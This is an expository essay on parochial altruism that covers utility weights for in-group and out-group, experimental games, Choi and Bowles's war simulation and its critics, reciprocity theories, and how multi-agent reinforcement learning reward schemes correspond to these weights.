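# Parochial altruism: cooperation within groups, hostility between them, and what group reward teaches AI agents

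## What parochial altruism is and how it is measured

Parochial altruism combines costly help for one's own group with hostility to people outside it. The usual example is a soldier who volunteers for a war, risking his life for his compatriots by fighting people from another group. Economists, anthropologists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists all study parochial altruism, but they define it slightly differently.

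The economists Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, ask why altruism towards one's own group and hostility towards outsiders are both common, when selection for traits with higher payoffs ought to eliminate them. Someone who gives things up for the group ends up with less than a neighbour who gives up nothing. Treating outsiders as enemies brings a risk of death and the loss of trade, alliances and mutual insurance against bad years. As part of their evidence, Choi and Bowles cite an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which people gave more to members of their own language group, and punished ungenerous behaviour towards their own people more heavily when the offender spoke another language.

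The idea is much older than the name. Charles Darwin, in *The Descent of Man* (1871), and later the statistician Karl Pearson thought war could foster solidarity within a group, and the biologist W. D. Hamilton speculated about how. Choi and Bowles wrote that nobody had examined the process systematically, and offered a model in which altruism and hostility could not have survived separately but could have evolved together through war.

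Most writers also credit them with the term. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) do so in *Parochial Altruism*, an editorial for a collection of studies, although their reference list includes a 2006 *Nature* article by Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr titled "Parochial altruism in humans". So the evolutionary theory attached to the phrase dates from 2007, but the phrase itself is probably older.

### What the two words mean

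Altruism means benefiting others at a cost to oneself. Bowles has used parochialism in two senses. In Choi and Bowles's 2007 paper and its model, it means hostility towards people of another ethnic, racial or other group. By 2008, as Ross and Pisor point out in *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism*, he defined it as "favouring ethnic, racial or other insiders over outsiders". A village that feeds its own children first and gives strangers what remains is parochial only in the 2008 sense. This wider sense is the better default because it leaves open whether outsiders come to any harm.

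Ross and Pisor also report two objections to the phrase. West and colleagues (2011) doubted that the behaviour is always altruistic, since a fighter may gain personally from a victory. Choi and Bowles's model meets this objection because the extra risk of death far outweighs the fighter's share of the winnings, but in a real raid it is often impossible to know which is greater. Krupp (2013) worried that researchers were calling harm to outsiders "altruistic" merely because it left insiders better off by comparison. Ross and Pisor agree with Krupp and treat parochial altruism as a combination of two behaviours, altruism towards insiders and spite towards outsiders.

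A further ambiguity, over whether parochial altruism means harming outsiders or only ignoring them, causes more trouble in the laboratory. De Dreu, Dussel and Ten Velden (2015), in *In intergroup conflict, self-sacrifice is stronger among pro-social individuals*, break parochial altruism down into a tendency to benefit the in-group and a tendency to "ignore, derogate, and harm" rival groups. Böhm (2016), in *Intuitive Participation in Aggressive Intergroup Conflict*, a commentary on that experiment, proposed separating weak from strong parochial altruism. In the weak form, people lack goodwill towards outsiders, and they help insiders while leaving outsiders alone. In the strong form, they feel ill will towards outsiders and help insiders by harming outsiders.

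### A function with two weights

A small formula keeps these meanings apart. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, describe a person's preferences as

u = x + αx_i + γx_o

Here x is what the person gets, x_i is what a representative member of the in-group gets, and x_o is what a representative member of the out-group gets. The weights α and γ are how much the person cares about the in-group member and the out-group member, respectively, compared with a weight of 1 on the self. With α = 0.5, the person values two euros for an in-group member as much as one euro for themselves.

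A person is altruistic if α is above zero, selfish if it is zero, and spiteful if it is below zero, meaning they would accept a loss to make a fellow insider lose. For outsiders, Böhm and colleagues call a positive γ out-group love, a γ of zero out-group neglect and a negative γ out-group hate. A person favours the in-group when γ is smaller than α, and is a universalist when the two are equal. Krupp and Ross and Pisor use "spite" for harm to outsiders, which the formula represents with γ, not α.

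Weak parochial altruism then corresponds to a positive α with γ at or near zero, and strong parochial altruism to a positive α with γ below zero. Parochial altruism is difficult to measure mostly because people can harm outsiders without having a negative γ. A person with α = 1 and γ = 0 bears outsiders no ill will, but will still harm them if that is the only way to help insiders.

Suppose somebody has to choose between two ways of distributing money. Under A, the chooser gets €10, an insider gets €10 and an outsider gets nothing. Under B, all three get €8.

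- A selfish chooser (α = 0, γ = 0) values A at 10 and B at 8, and picks A.
- A chooser who cares about insiders and is indifferent to outsiders (α = 1, γ = 0) values A at 20 and B at 16, and picks A.
- A chooser who cares about insiders and hates outsiders (α = 1, γ = −1) values A at 20 and B at 8, and picks A.

Only a universalist (α = 1, γ = 1) picks B, valuing it at 24 and the alternative at 20. An observer who sees the outsider get nothing therefore learns very little about the chooser's motive. To identify a hateful chooser, the experimenter has to hold the chooser's and insider's payoffs fixed. If each gets €10 either way and only the outsider's €8 is at stake, a hateful chooser has a reason to withhold it that selfish and indifferent choosers lack.

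### Asking people directly

Böhm and colleagues built their measure on this principle. They start from an established test of six dictator games, in which one person divides money and the recipient has no say. In the original test, participants divide money between themselves and someone else, which yields an estimate of α. Earlier researchers often ran such tests twice, once with an insider and once with an outsider as the recipient, and took the difference as the measure of group bias. But a thoroughly selfish person keeps everything both times, so the difference is zero and the person appears unprejudiced.

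So the new measure adds a second set of the same six games in which the chooser's own payment is fixed and only the payments to an insider and an outsider vary. This removes self-interest, leaving only γ relative to α. The researchers sort the answers into four types: xenial (favouring outsiders), universalist, weakly parochial and strongly parochial. They left out a third set, which would trade the chooser's payment against an outsider's, reasoning that it adds nothing if people's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C.

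When 156 German students took the test twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.66 on the individual measure and 0.58 on the group measure, and roughly four in five students were classified as the same type both times. That is respectable reliability for sorting a population into types, but rather noisy for classifying one person. The formula, a simple weighted sum, also cannot represent someone who always puts the self first and prefers insiders only when nothing of their own is at stake. Böhm and colleagues concede that the linear form breaks down when α is exactly zero, but they argue that the test only requires people to be able to rank the options in front of them.

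### Four games

Most of the evidence about parochial altruism comes from games played for real money, in which researchers infer players' motives from their choices. Asking people directly about their motives is a fairly recent approach.

In a simple prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to pay €1 to give the other €2. If both pay, each gains €1, and if neither pays, neither gains. Yet each earns more by keeping the euro, whatever the other does. In terms of the formula, a player pays an insider when 2α exceeds 1 and an outsider when 2γ exceeds 1. Researchers often compare how people treat insiders and outsiders. But refusing to pay an outsider is weak evidence of hostility, because anyone with γ below one half would refuse, whether they feel hatred, indifference or mild goodwill. Players may also cooperate more with insiders simply because they expect insiders to cooperate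 back more often.

The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In Choi and Bowles's version, each contributor pays a cost c to produce something of value b, which all n members share equally, where b > c > b/n. With four people, a cost of €1 and a value of €2, each member receives 50 cents from every contribution, so the contributor loses 50 cents and the other three gain €1.50 in total. The group is richer when everybody contributes, but each member earns more by not contributing. The game has no outsiders, so it can measure altruism but not parochialism.

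The intergroup prisoner's dilemma puts two such groups against each other. Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, used a version with three players on each side. Each player can keep an endowment worth €40 or give it to a between-group pool. Each contribution pays €20 to every member of the giver's group, including the giver, and takes €20 from every member of the other group. If all three members of one group give and the other group keeps its money, the givers end with €60 each and the others lose €20 each. If all six give, the gains and losses cancel and everybody ends with nothing, whereas each would have €40 if nobody gave. So the individual does best by keeping the money, the group does best when its members give, and the six players together do best when nobody gives.

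A contribution in this game always helps insiders and harms outsiders at once, so its motive is ambiguous. Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv (2008), in *“In-group love” and “out-group hate” as motives for individual participation in intergroup conflict*, introduced the maximizing-difference game to separate the two motives. It adds a within-group pool with the same cost to the giver and the same benefit to insiders, but no effect on outsiders. Weisel and Böhm then devised a positive variant, in which the between-group pool gives each outsider €20 and the within-group pool still has no effect on outsiders. The payoffs below are theirs. The last column applies the formula, counting α once for each of the two other insiders and γ once for each of the three outsiders, which is the natural extension from one representative person to several.

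| Choice | Available in | Self | Each other insider | Each outsider | Value to the chooser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | all three games | +€40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Between-group pool (harmful) | intergroup prisoner's dilemma, maximizing-difference game | +€20 | +€20 | −€20 | 20 + 40α − 60γ |
| Within-group pool | maximizing-difference game, positive variant | +€20 | +€20 | 0 | 20 + 40α |
| Between-group pool (helpful) | positive variant | +€20 | +€20 | +€20 | 20 + 40α + 60γ |

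Putting numbers into the last column gives the best move for different kinds of player.

| Player | Intergroup prisoner's dilemma | Maximizing-difference game | Positive variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (α = 0, γ = 0) | keep | keep | keep |
| Helps insiders, neglects outsiders (α = 1, γ = 0) | harmful pool | either pool | either pool |
| Helps insiders, hates outsiders (α = 1, γ = −1) | harmful pool | harmful pool | within-group pool |
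| Universalist (α = 1, γ = 1) | keep | within-group pool | helpful pool |
| Ignores insiders, hates outsiders (α = 0, γ = −1) | harmful pool | harmful pool | keep |

In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, people may contribute out of love for their group, hatred of the rivals, or both. Even a player with some goodwill towards outsiders (α = 1, γ = 0.2) contributes, because they value contributing at 48 and keeping the money at 40. Keeping the money is also ambiguous, since both selfish players and universalists, who refuse to do harm, do it. The game can show how far people will go along with a conflict that somebody has set up for them, which is often worth knowing.

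The maximizing-difference game is a better measure of out-group hate. Once a player has decided to contribute, the two pools differ only by 60γ, so only a player with a negative γ strictly prefers the harmful one. Weisel and Böhm treat contributions to the harmful pool as fairly clear signs of out-group hate and keeping the money as plainly selfish, but both interpretations need qualification.

A player with γ = 0 has no reason to prefer either pool and may put money into the harmful one at random. Böhm therefore argued in a 2016 commentary that the amounts in the two pools have to be compared. More money in the harmful pool than in the peaceful one suggests a negative attitude to outsiders, equal amounts suggest indifference, and less suggests a positive attitude. On that reading, the experiment by De Dreu and colleagues, in which mentally tired participants gave more to the harmful pool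 but still gave most to the peaceful one, showed attitudes to outsiders becoming less positive, not hatred. Keeping the money shows that a player cares less than a certain amount about insiders, but it doesn't rule out ill will toward outsiders. A player with α = 0 and a mild dislike of outsiders (γ = −0.1) values the harmful pool at 26 and so keeps the 40.

No version of the game separates the wish to hurt outsiders from the wish to stay ahead of them, because both produce a negative γ. The game also leaves out self-defence, since contributing does not block the other side's contributions.

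The positive variant raises a harder problem for the formula. In the formula, withholding €20 from an outsider is equivalent to taking €20 from one, so the same γ should apply to both. But Weisel and Böhm found people more willing to withhold than to take. γ therefore summarises how a person behaves in a particular kind of situation, and we shouldn't expect it to be the same in another.

### Where the weights might come from

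All four games are mixed-motive games, meaning that the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Chess is not one, because one player's gain is the other's loss, and neither is carrying a table upstairs together, because nobody gains unless both do. The outcome of a mixed-motive game depends heavily on the weights that the players bring to it, so the next question is what process produces them.

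One candidate explanation for altruism in people is selection between groups. Within any one group, a contributor to a public good does worse than a free rider (by c − b/n in Choi and Bowles's notation), so altruists have fewer children than their neighbours and their share of the group shrinks. But groups with many altruists do better on average than groups with few. If groups compete, and the offspring of the winners replace the members of the losing groups, altruism can spread through the whole population even while the altruists' share shrinks within every group. Biologists dispute how often selection between groups has been strong enough to outweigh selection within them.

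For artificial agents, the process is reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the program so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more frequent. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way in a shared environment, and each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. The source of the pressure is known because the designer writes the reward.

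We can therefore read the weights of a training signal from its definition. Suppose an agent belongs to a team of m agents, and each agent in the environment collects its own reward.

- Under group reward, the signal is the average reward of the agent's own team. Multiplying it by m, which does not change which behaviour scores best, gives the agent's own reward plus that of each teammate at full weight. Outsiders do not appear. So α = 1 and γ = 0, which is out-group neglect.
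- Under relative group reward, the signal is the own team's average minus a rival team's average. With teams of equal size, α = 1 and γ = −1, which is out-group hate. (If the rival team has k members, γ is −m/k.)
- Under system reward, the signal is the average over every agent in the environment, so α = 1 and γ = 1, the universalist's weights.

An agent that receives only its own reward has the same weights as a selfish player, α = 0 and γ = 0. Any contest that gives the winning team a positive reward and the losing team a negative one uses relative group reward, even if the designer doesn't think of it that way.

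The game table shows which choices these signals favour. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, an agent with group reward scores best by using the harmful pool, because its team collects 60 instead of 40 and the 60 that the outsiders lose is not counted. When the peaceful pool is also available, the two pools score the same, so group reward pushes the agent neither towards harm nor away from it. The pool it settles on may then depend on which one it happened to try early in training. With relative group reward, the harmful pool scores 120 and the peaceful one 60, so the push towards harm is strong and constant. An agent with system reward scores best by keeping the money in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma, and by using the peaceful pool when it is available.

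These weights describe the reward signal, but a trained agent may end up pursuing something else. It learns whatever habits earned reward in the situations it met during training, and those habits may or may not amount to caring about teammates or carry over to kinds of outsiders it never met. Similarly, a history of selection for success in war need not have given people a preference as simple as a negative γ.

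Two questions remain. The first is whether helping insiders at personal sacrifice and harming outsiders are really linked in people and, if so, what caused the link. The second is whether rewarding trained agents for their group's success makes them aggressive toward agents and humans outside the group or merely indifferent to them.

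## The view that war made altruism and hostility evolve together

Choi and Bowles trace the link between the two traits to war. On their account, groups with many people who were both altruistic and hostile to outsiders tended to defeat groups with few such people and settle their land, which made up for the traits' disadvantages to each person who had them. They modeled this idea in a computer simulation of foraging groups, with settings that resemble human life between about 125,000 and 7,000 years ago. In the model, "parochial" means only "hostile to outsiders".

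### Four types of people

Each simulated person inherits two traits. One makes the person an altruist or a non-altruist, and the other makes them parochial or tolerant, which gives four types.

| Type | Pays into the public good | Gains from peaceful contact with other groups | Fights in wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | yes | no | yes |
| Tolerant altruist | yes | yes | no |
| Parochial non-altruist | no | no | no |
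| Tolerant non-altruist | no | yes | no |

Only parochial altruists fight. Parochial non-altruists are hostile to outsiders too, but they won't risk death for the benefit of their group.

The model represents behaviours and has no weights like α and γ. But its parochial people turn down exchanges that would have benefited them. Someone who merely ignored outsiders (γ = 0) would have no reason to do that, so these people seem closer to having a negative γ.

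### What happens in a generation

The simulation has 20 groups, each with 26 people of a single generation. A whole group would number about 78, or roughly three foraging bands. Everyone starts as a tolerant non-altruist, and the other three types first appear through mutation. *Algorithm Structure for the Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007), a separate document, lists the steps that the program repeats 50,000 times.

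1. **Contact.** Each group meets another group. To find the probability that the contact turns hostile, the program multiplies the two groups' shares of tolerant people and subtracts the result from 1. In a peaceful contact, each tolerant person gains 0.001 for every tolerant person on the other side.
2. **War.** The probability that a hostile contact becomes a war equals the gap between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Evenly matched groups therefore never fight, an assumption that Choi and Bowles take from research on primates. The stronger group wins with a probability of one half plus half the gap. Otherwise the war ends in a draw, so the weaker group never wins.
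3. **Deaths.** Each fighter on either side dies with a probability of 14%. If one side loses, each of its remaining members, fighter or not, then dies with a probability of 2.5 times the gap.
4. **Repopulation.** Children of randomly chosen couples from the winning group take the places of the dead in both groups.
5. **The public good.** The 26 members play the public goods game with a cost c of 0.01 and a benefit b of 0.02, so an altruist gets back less than 0.001 from their own contribution.
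6. **Reproduction.** People become parents in proportion to their share of the group's payoffs. A child inherits each trait from either parent at random, apart from a mutation rate of 0.005.
7. **Migration.** A quarter of each group leaves and joins a randomly chosen group.

Two of these choices make the hypothesis harder to confirm. First, a child inherits the two traits independently, so the inheritance rule doesn't tie altruism to hostility. For example, a parochial altruist and a tolerant non-altruist have children of all four types in equal numbers. Second, the size of each group is fixed, so a generous group becomes richer but can't use its wealth to have more children than a selfish group unless it conquers another group.

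### One encounter

Suppose that 60% of group i are parochial altruists and 30% are tolerant, while in group j, 40% are parochial altruists and 50% are tolerant. Contact between the groups is hostile with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Group i's share of parochial altruists is 0.2 higher than group j's, so a hostile contact becomes a war with probability 0.2, and group i wins that war with probability 0.6. The contact has four possible outcomes.

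| Outcome | Probability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful contact | 0.15 | tolerant people on both sides gain |
| Hostile contact without war | 0.68 | nobody gains and nobody dies |
| Drawn war | 0.068 | 14% of the fighters on each side die |
| War that group i wins | 0.102 | 14% of the fighters on each side die, then half of group j's survivors |

If the contact is peaceful, a tolerant member of group i gains 0.001 × 13 = 0.013, slightly more than an altruist contributes to the public good. Hostile members miss out on this gain, so hostility lowers their payoff even when nobody dies.

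If group i wins a war, it loses about 2 of its 26 people. Group j loses one or two fighters and then half of its remaining members, about 14 people in all, and children from group i take their places. Averaged over all four outcomes, about 3.6% of the 52 people in this pairing die from war per generation.

### Why neither trait spreads alone

Hostile contact depends on how many people are parochial, but war depends on how many are parochial altruists. In a population of parochial non-altruists, every contact is hostile but nobody fights, so no group conquers another and everyone loses the benefits of exchange. Tolerant mutants will do better once there are a few of them in each group. In a population of tolerant altruists, no contact is hostile, so nothing offsets the free rider's advantage and altruism dies out.

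When the traits occur together, there are both fighters and hostile contacts, so there are wars. But parochial altruists do worse than everyone else in their own group, and the wars have to make up for that. In the encounter above, the gains and losses nearly cancel. Assume for simplicity that all altruists in the two groups are parochial, so that altruists are half of the 52 people. When group i wins, the deaths of its fighters lower its own share of altruists from 60% to 56%, but its settlers raise the share in group j from 40% to 47%, and the share across both groups rises to almost 52%. A draw kills fighters without opening any land, and the overall share falls to about 46% if each group replaces its own dead. Two in five of these wars end in a draw, so on average the altruists' share falls very slightly.

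If the groups are less equal, with 70% parochial altruists in one and 30% in the other, war is twice as likely, and the stronger side wins seven times out of ten. The death rate among the losers is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, so nobody in the losing group survives. A victory raises the altruists' share of the two groups from 50% to 67%, and their average share over victories and draws is about 61%.

Lopsided wars therefore account for most of the spread of parochial altruism, and Choi and Bowles give the same explanation in more general terms. Since well-matched groups avoid war, the groups that parochial altruists fight and defeat tend to contain more of the other three types. A fighter's sacrifice helps everyone in his group, and most members of a winning group are usually parochial altruists too. Peace similarly favors tolerant people, because only groups with many of them are likely to have peaceful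 contact with each other, so tolerant people get most of the gains from exchange.

### Two long-lived states

Over a long run, the simulated population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the warlike state, about two-thirds of people are parochial altruists and three-quarters of contacts between groups are hostile. In the peaceful state, 4% are parochial altruists and 24% of contacts are hostile. (The three-quarters is lower than the hostility rule suggests. If two-thirds of people are parochial altruists, at most a third are tolerant, and 1 − ⅓ × ⅓ is about 0.89. Choi and Bowles don't explain the difference in the article.)

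In the warlike state, 3.6% of the population die in war each generation. Choi and Bowles consider this rate modest, since an estimate from archaeology and ethnography is more than three times as high. The worked encounter also gives 3.6%, but by coincidence.

A population moves from one state to the other rarely but quickly, in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. It can move in either direction if chance mutations, migrations and war results carry it past a tipping point. War is most frequent between the two states, when 40 to 70% of people are parochial altruists, because the groups then differ most. Once nearly everyone is a parochial altruist, groups are too evenly matched to fight often.

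Plausible changes to b and c have little effect on the results, which depend much more on how the population is structured. Larger groups and more migration both reduce the number of parochial altruists and the number of war deaths, because they make groups more alike. Heavier losses among the defeated increase both. This matters because the benchmark assumes very heavy losses. As the 70-to-30 example showed, a gap of 0.4 is enough for the winners to wipe out the losers. Choi and Bowles also tried a version in which the winning fighters kill fewer of the losers and have children with the survivors, and it favoured parochial altruism even more strongly.

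They used the model to interpret the experiment in Papua New Guinea. Tolerant altruists should give to insiders and outsiders alike and punish offenders from any group, whereas parochial altruists should give mainly to their own people and punish those who harm them. Punishment in the experiment cost the target three times as much as it cost the punisher, so punishing an outsider improved the relative position of the punisher's group. They argue that family ties could not explain the giving, because a gift cost the giver exactly as much as the recipient gained, and evolution would not favour such gifts even between identical twins.

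Choi and Bowles write that there is no evidence that the two hypothetical genes in their simulation exist, or that genes of this kind could produce behaviour as complex as helping others and fighting wars. They claim only that if a genetic predisposition to war exists, it could have evolved alongside altruism in this way. They add that any conclusions about people today would have to account for learning from parents, peers and other adults, since teaching and accidental exposure can redirect or override people's parochialism.

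### Starting wars and winning them

A simulation shows what happens only for the settings tried. In *War and the evolution of belligerence and bravery* (2008), Lehmann and Feldman derived formulas for a related model that show the effects of group size and migration. They also divided the traits differently. A belligerent man makes his group more likely to attack another group, and loses time and energy whether or not there is a war. A brave man makes his group more likely to win, and risks injury or death only when there is a battle. They compare belligerence with parochialism in Choi and Bowles's model, and bravery with altruism.

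The model has a very large number of groups, each with N men and N women. A group attacks another with probability a, and the attacker wins with probability w. The winners' sons and daughters then take over an average share x of the places in the conquered group. A share s of young people stay in the group of their birth, and the rest migrate. In large groups, belligerence spreads if its cost, divided by the extra probability of attack that it brings, is below

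2wxs(1 + ks²) / (N[1 − s²(1 − k)]), where k = 2awx(1 − x).

The limit for bravery is the same except that 4 replaces 2w. Since w is at most 1, the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which bravery can spread is at least twice that for belligerence. This is because a brave man helps his group both when it attacks and when it defends itself, while belligerence helps only if an attack succeeds.

The table gives these limits for a = 0.2, w = 0.5 and x = 0.5. The third column shows how far the limit for belligerence falls if the men in a group are no more closely related than strangers.

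| Men per group, share who migrate | Belligerence | Belligerence, group members unrelated | Bravery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 10% | 0.081 | 0.019 | 0.33 |
| 50, 10% | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.16 |
| 25, 25% | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 50, 25% | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.07 |

Larger groups and more migration both lower the limits, as in the simulation. Lehmann and Feldman see their results as confirming Choi and Bowles's finding that both traits can evolve. They also found that it is enough for men to win mates at the expense of the defeated men, or for women to win territory at the expense of the defeated women. When only women gain, the fighters get nothing for themselves, and their traits spread only because the women who gain the land are likely to be their relatives.

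But the model weakens the claim that altruism and hostility need each other. Lehmann and Feldman follow each trait while holding the other fixed, and bravery can spread among groups that already raid each other occasionally, without anybody becoming more belligerent. Bravery's harms and benefits arise only in battle, so the frequency of war mostly determines how fast bravery spreads and has little effect on whether it does. The traits are still linked, since bravery is useless without attacks and belligerence is useless without victories, but more loosely than in the simulation, where altruism and hostility each died out without the other.

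Selection in the model is strong partly because a father's genes are assumed to determine how his sons behave, and a father sacrifices a son more readily than the son would sacrifice himself. Lehmann and Feldman estimate that selection for bravery could fall by as much as half if sons' own genes determined their behaviour. Their formulas also assume that the traits have only small effects on reproduction, which is hard to reconcile with wars as destructive as those in the simulations.

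In both models group size is fixed, so the victors benefit by taking over places in the defeated group. A victorious group might instead grow larger. Lehmann (2011) considers both possibilities in *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*.

### Hidden benefits and shared ancestry

Rusch and colleagues accept that Choi and Bowles's argument is logically consistent, given certain assumptions about how often ancestral groups fought, how brutally, and how the conflicts were structured. They describe the evidence for these assumptions as mixed, and Rusch had already argued elsewhere that the assumptions needed refining. Critics object in particular to two features of the model, both of which follow from its rules for war.

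Fighters may gain more for themselves than the word "altruist" suggests. Take a parochial altruist in group j, the weaker side in the worked encounter. He has a 2.4% chance of dying as a fighter and a further 4.4% chance of dying in the killing that follows a defeat, so 6.8% in total. If he stays hostile but refuses to fight, his group of 26 has one fighter fewer, and the gap widens from 0.2 to about 0.24. War and defeat both become more likely, and the victors kill about 60% of the losers instead of 50%. His chance of dying rises to 7.5%, so in this particular encounter fighting protects him as well as his group.

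This doesn't hold everywhere. In group i, a man who refuses to fight runs no risk, while a fighter accepts a 2.4% risk of death for a somewhat better chance of having children on conquered land. Choi and Bowles knew about such benefits and reported that, in their simulations, the added risk of death far outweighs them. In most states, someone who switched to being a parochial altruist would lose more than the 0.01 given up for the public good. So the objection shows that the size of the fighters' sacrifice depends on details such as group size and the rule that more one-sided wars are deadlier, not that the fighters are selfish. In a group of several hundred, one man would barely affect the outcome and his personal benefit would almost vanish, but parochial altruism also becomes rarer in the model as groups grow.

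The other feature is relatedness, meaning how much more likely two people are to share a gene than two people picked at random from the whole population. W. D. Hamilton showed in the 1960s that a gene for altruism spreads when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the loss to the altruist. Choi and Bowles deny that this drives their result. They say preferential association with close kin plays no part, because the groups are fairly large and people migrate and choose mates at random.

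Critics reply that the model's rules for war produce relatedness anyway. Three-quarters of people stay where they were born. After a defeat like group j's, children from a single small community take more than half of the places, and some of them share a parent. The people who benefit from a fighter's death are therefore more likely than strangers to carry his genes, although nobody in the model chooses to live with family. Lehmann and Feldman calculate the largest loss to an individual at which belligerence can still spread. Relatedness raises that limit more than fourfold with 10% migration and roughly doubles it with 25%, the rate Choi and Bowles use. Lehmann and Feldman conclude that relatedness plays a crucial role.

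Kay, Keller and Lehmann (2020), in *The evolution of altruism and the serial rediscovery*, found the same thing across the wider literature. They reviewed 195 of the most prominent papers on the evolution of altruism and cooperation, 89 of which contained a model in which altruism could evolve. In 43 of these, the researchers attributed altruism to something other than relatedness. Kay and colleagues concluded that in all 43, people interact and reproduce locally, and so end up helping relatives. They inferred this from each model's assumptions and did not calculate relatedness case by case. The two papers are not independent, because Lehmann co-wrote both. Even so, the reasoning applies directly to a simulation with small groups and limited migration.

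Much of this dispute is about what to call the mechanism. Choi and Bowles say that fighters benefit other parochial altruists because wars are uneven, and Hamilton's followers say that fighters benefit people who share their genes. Both can describe the same process. Choi and Bowles's claim that kin play no part is hard to defend, but their idea that war matters is still sound. When the size of a group is fixed, ordinary help mostly gives your neighbours' children an advantage over your own, which cancels the benefit of helping relatives. Conquest avoids this by opening up places elsewhere. Similarly, Lehmann and Feldman say bravery evolves so easily in their model because a brave man's group gains without its members having to compete harder with each other.

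### Genes or customs

Critics have objected most strongly to the model's assumptions about genes and prehistory. Böhm and colleagues write that most scholars now consider the model implausible as an account of how human genes evolved. But they distinguish this genetic reading from a cultural one, in which the same kind of model describes preferences that change within a person's lifetime or over a few generations.

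In a cultural version, behaviour spreads as people learn it from parents, neighbours and leaders. A defeated group's customs can disappear without the group dying, since its survivors may adopt those of the winners. Genetic relatedness shrinks as groups grow, but Lehmann and Feldman point out that people can go on sharing customs in a group of any size. Under certain conditions on how people learn, their formulas apply to culture too, and belligerence and bravery could then evolve in large societies, whereas Lehmann and Feldman take the genetic version only as far as groups of about 50 men and 50 women.

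Kay and colleagues argue that in cultural models, altruism still spreads only when altruists tend to help people who share their customs. The pressure towards altruism can be weaker or stronger than with genes, depending on how people learn from each other. A cultural reading therefore needs its own evidence about learning. It also can't reuse the simulation's numbers, because Choi and Bowles chose the group size, migration rate and death rates to fit foragers, and calculated the 200 generations for traits that pass from parent to child.

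The two readings also imply different effects of war on survivors. In the simulation, nobody changes type, so a survivor is as hostile or generous after a war as before it. Wars change the mix of types because some people die and others have more children. Böhm and colleagues use the model to predict that people exposed to conflict become more altruistic and more parochial. That requires a psychological process that Choi and Bowles's rules do not include, and Böhm and colleagues acknowledge that earlier theories explain little about how it would work.

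## The view that people can favour insiders without hating outsiders

In Choi and Bowles's model, altruism survives only because hostile groups fight wars. Yet people favour insiders even in groups that last an hour and have nothing to fight over. The psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues reported this in 1971, using what psychologists now call minimal groups. In a typical experiment, the experimenter sorts strangers by whether they prefer paintings by Paul Klee or Wassily Kandinsky. The participants never talk to each other, but they usually give more to people who share their taste. The two groups have no reason to fear each other, so several researchers have looked for causes of favouritism that require neither war nor ill will.

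### Helping people who may return the favour

In 1999 the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues proposed that people help insiders because they expect other insiders to help them in turn. They called this bounded generalized reciprocity. "Generalized" means that the return doesn't have to come from the person who received the help. For example, Anna helps Ben, Clara hears about it, and later Clara helps Anna. "Bounded" means that such exchanges stop at the edge of the group, because news of who helped whom spreads roughly that far.

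Mifune, Hashimoto and Yamagishi (2010), in *Altruism toward in-group members as a reputation mechanism*, explain why being generous to insiders builds a useful reputation, while being generous to outsiders mostly doesn't. Some people are conditional altruists, who help those with a record of helping others and refuse to help egoists. If a community has enough of them, a generous person gets back more than they give up. This works only if people know how others have behaved. In the simplest model, by Nowak and Sigmund (1998), they need to know whether a person helped on the last occasion. In more demanding models they also need to know how the recipient had treated somebody else before that. A stranger who sees a generous act is unlikely to tell anyone the giver will meet again, but a neighbour may well do so. Yamagishi and Mifune (2008), in *Does Shared Group Membership Promote Altruism?*,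 compare helping insiders to buying a ticket into the group's system of exchange.

A minimal group has no such system, since its members will never hear of each other again. Yamagishi and his colleagues reply that people help insiders by default because helping when nobody is keeping track is a much smaller mistake than refusing when others are. Suppose that helping costs €1, and that a reputation for selfishness would cost €10 in lost help later. Helping is then the better choice whenever the chance that reputation matters is above 10%. On this view, people carry the habit into the laboratory and drop it only when something makes it obvious that helping can't benefit them.

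This leads to a prediction that most other accounts don't make. Suppose the giver and the recipient both belong to the Klee group, but only the giver knows it. The recipient can't tell that the gift came from a fellow member, so the giver can't expect favours for being one. If people favour insiders because they want insiders to do well, they should still do so here, since the recipient gains just as much. If they favour insiders because they expect something in return, the favouritism should fade.

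Yamagishi and his colleagues have mostly found that people stop favouring insiders when they have no reason to expect favours in return, but there are exceptions. In Yamagishi and Mifune's *Social exchange and solidarity* (2009), the favouritism disappeared among women but persisted among men. In *On-going group interactions, ingroup favoritism, and reward allocation experiment*, Makimura and Yamagishi found that people in groups with continuing contact favoured insiders even when the insiders could not reward them back.

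Bounded generalized reciprocity gives nobody a reason to harm outsiders. Insiders help each other because they expect help in return, and outsiders don't get that help. A person with α = 0 and γ = 0 could behave this way. Under this theory, parochial altruism involves no hostility and much less altruism, since the giver expects to gain. Imagawa and colleagues (2026) still describe favouritism in these terms, as a by-product of strong cooperation within the group.

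Reciprocity could still help explain why people fight in wars, because a group can honour the fighters who come home and shun the men who refused to go. Choi and Bowles's simulation leaves out reputation, so it doesn't test this possibility. A defender of the war account can object that nobody can reward the dead, and that a good reputation is a poor reward for taking a 14% chance of dying in each war, the risk a fighter faces in the simulation. This objection shows that reciprocity has far more to explain in a war than in a game played for small sums, but it doesn't rule reciprocity out.

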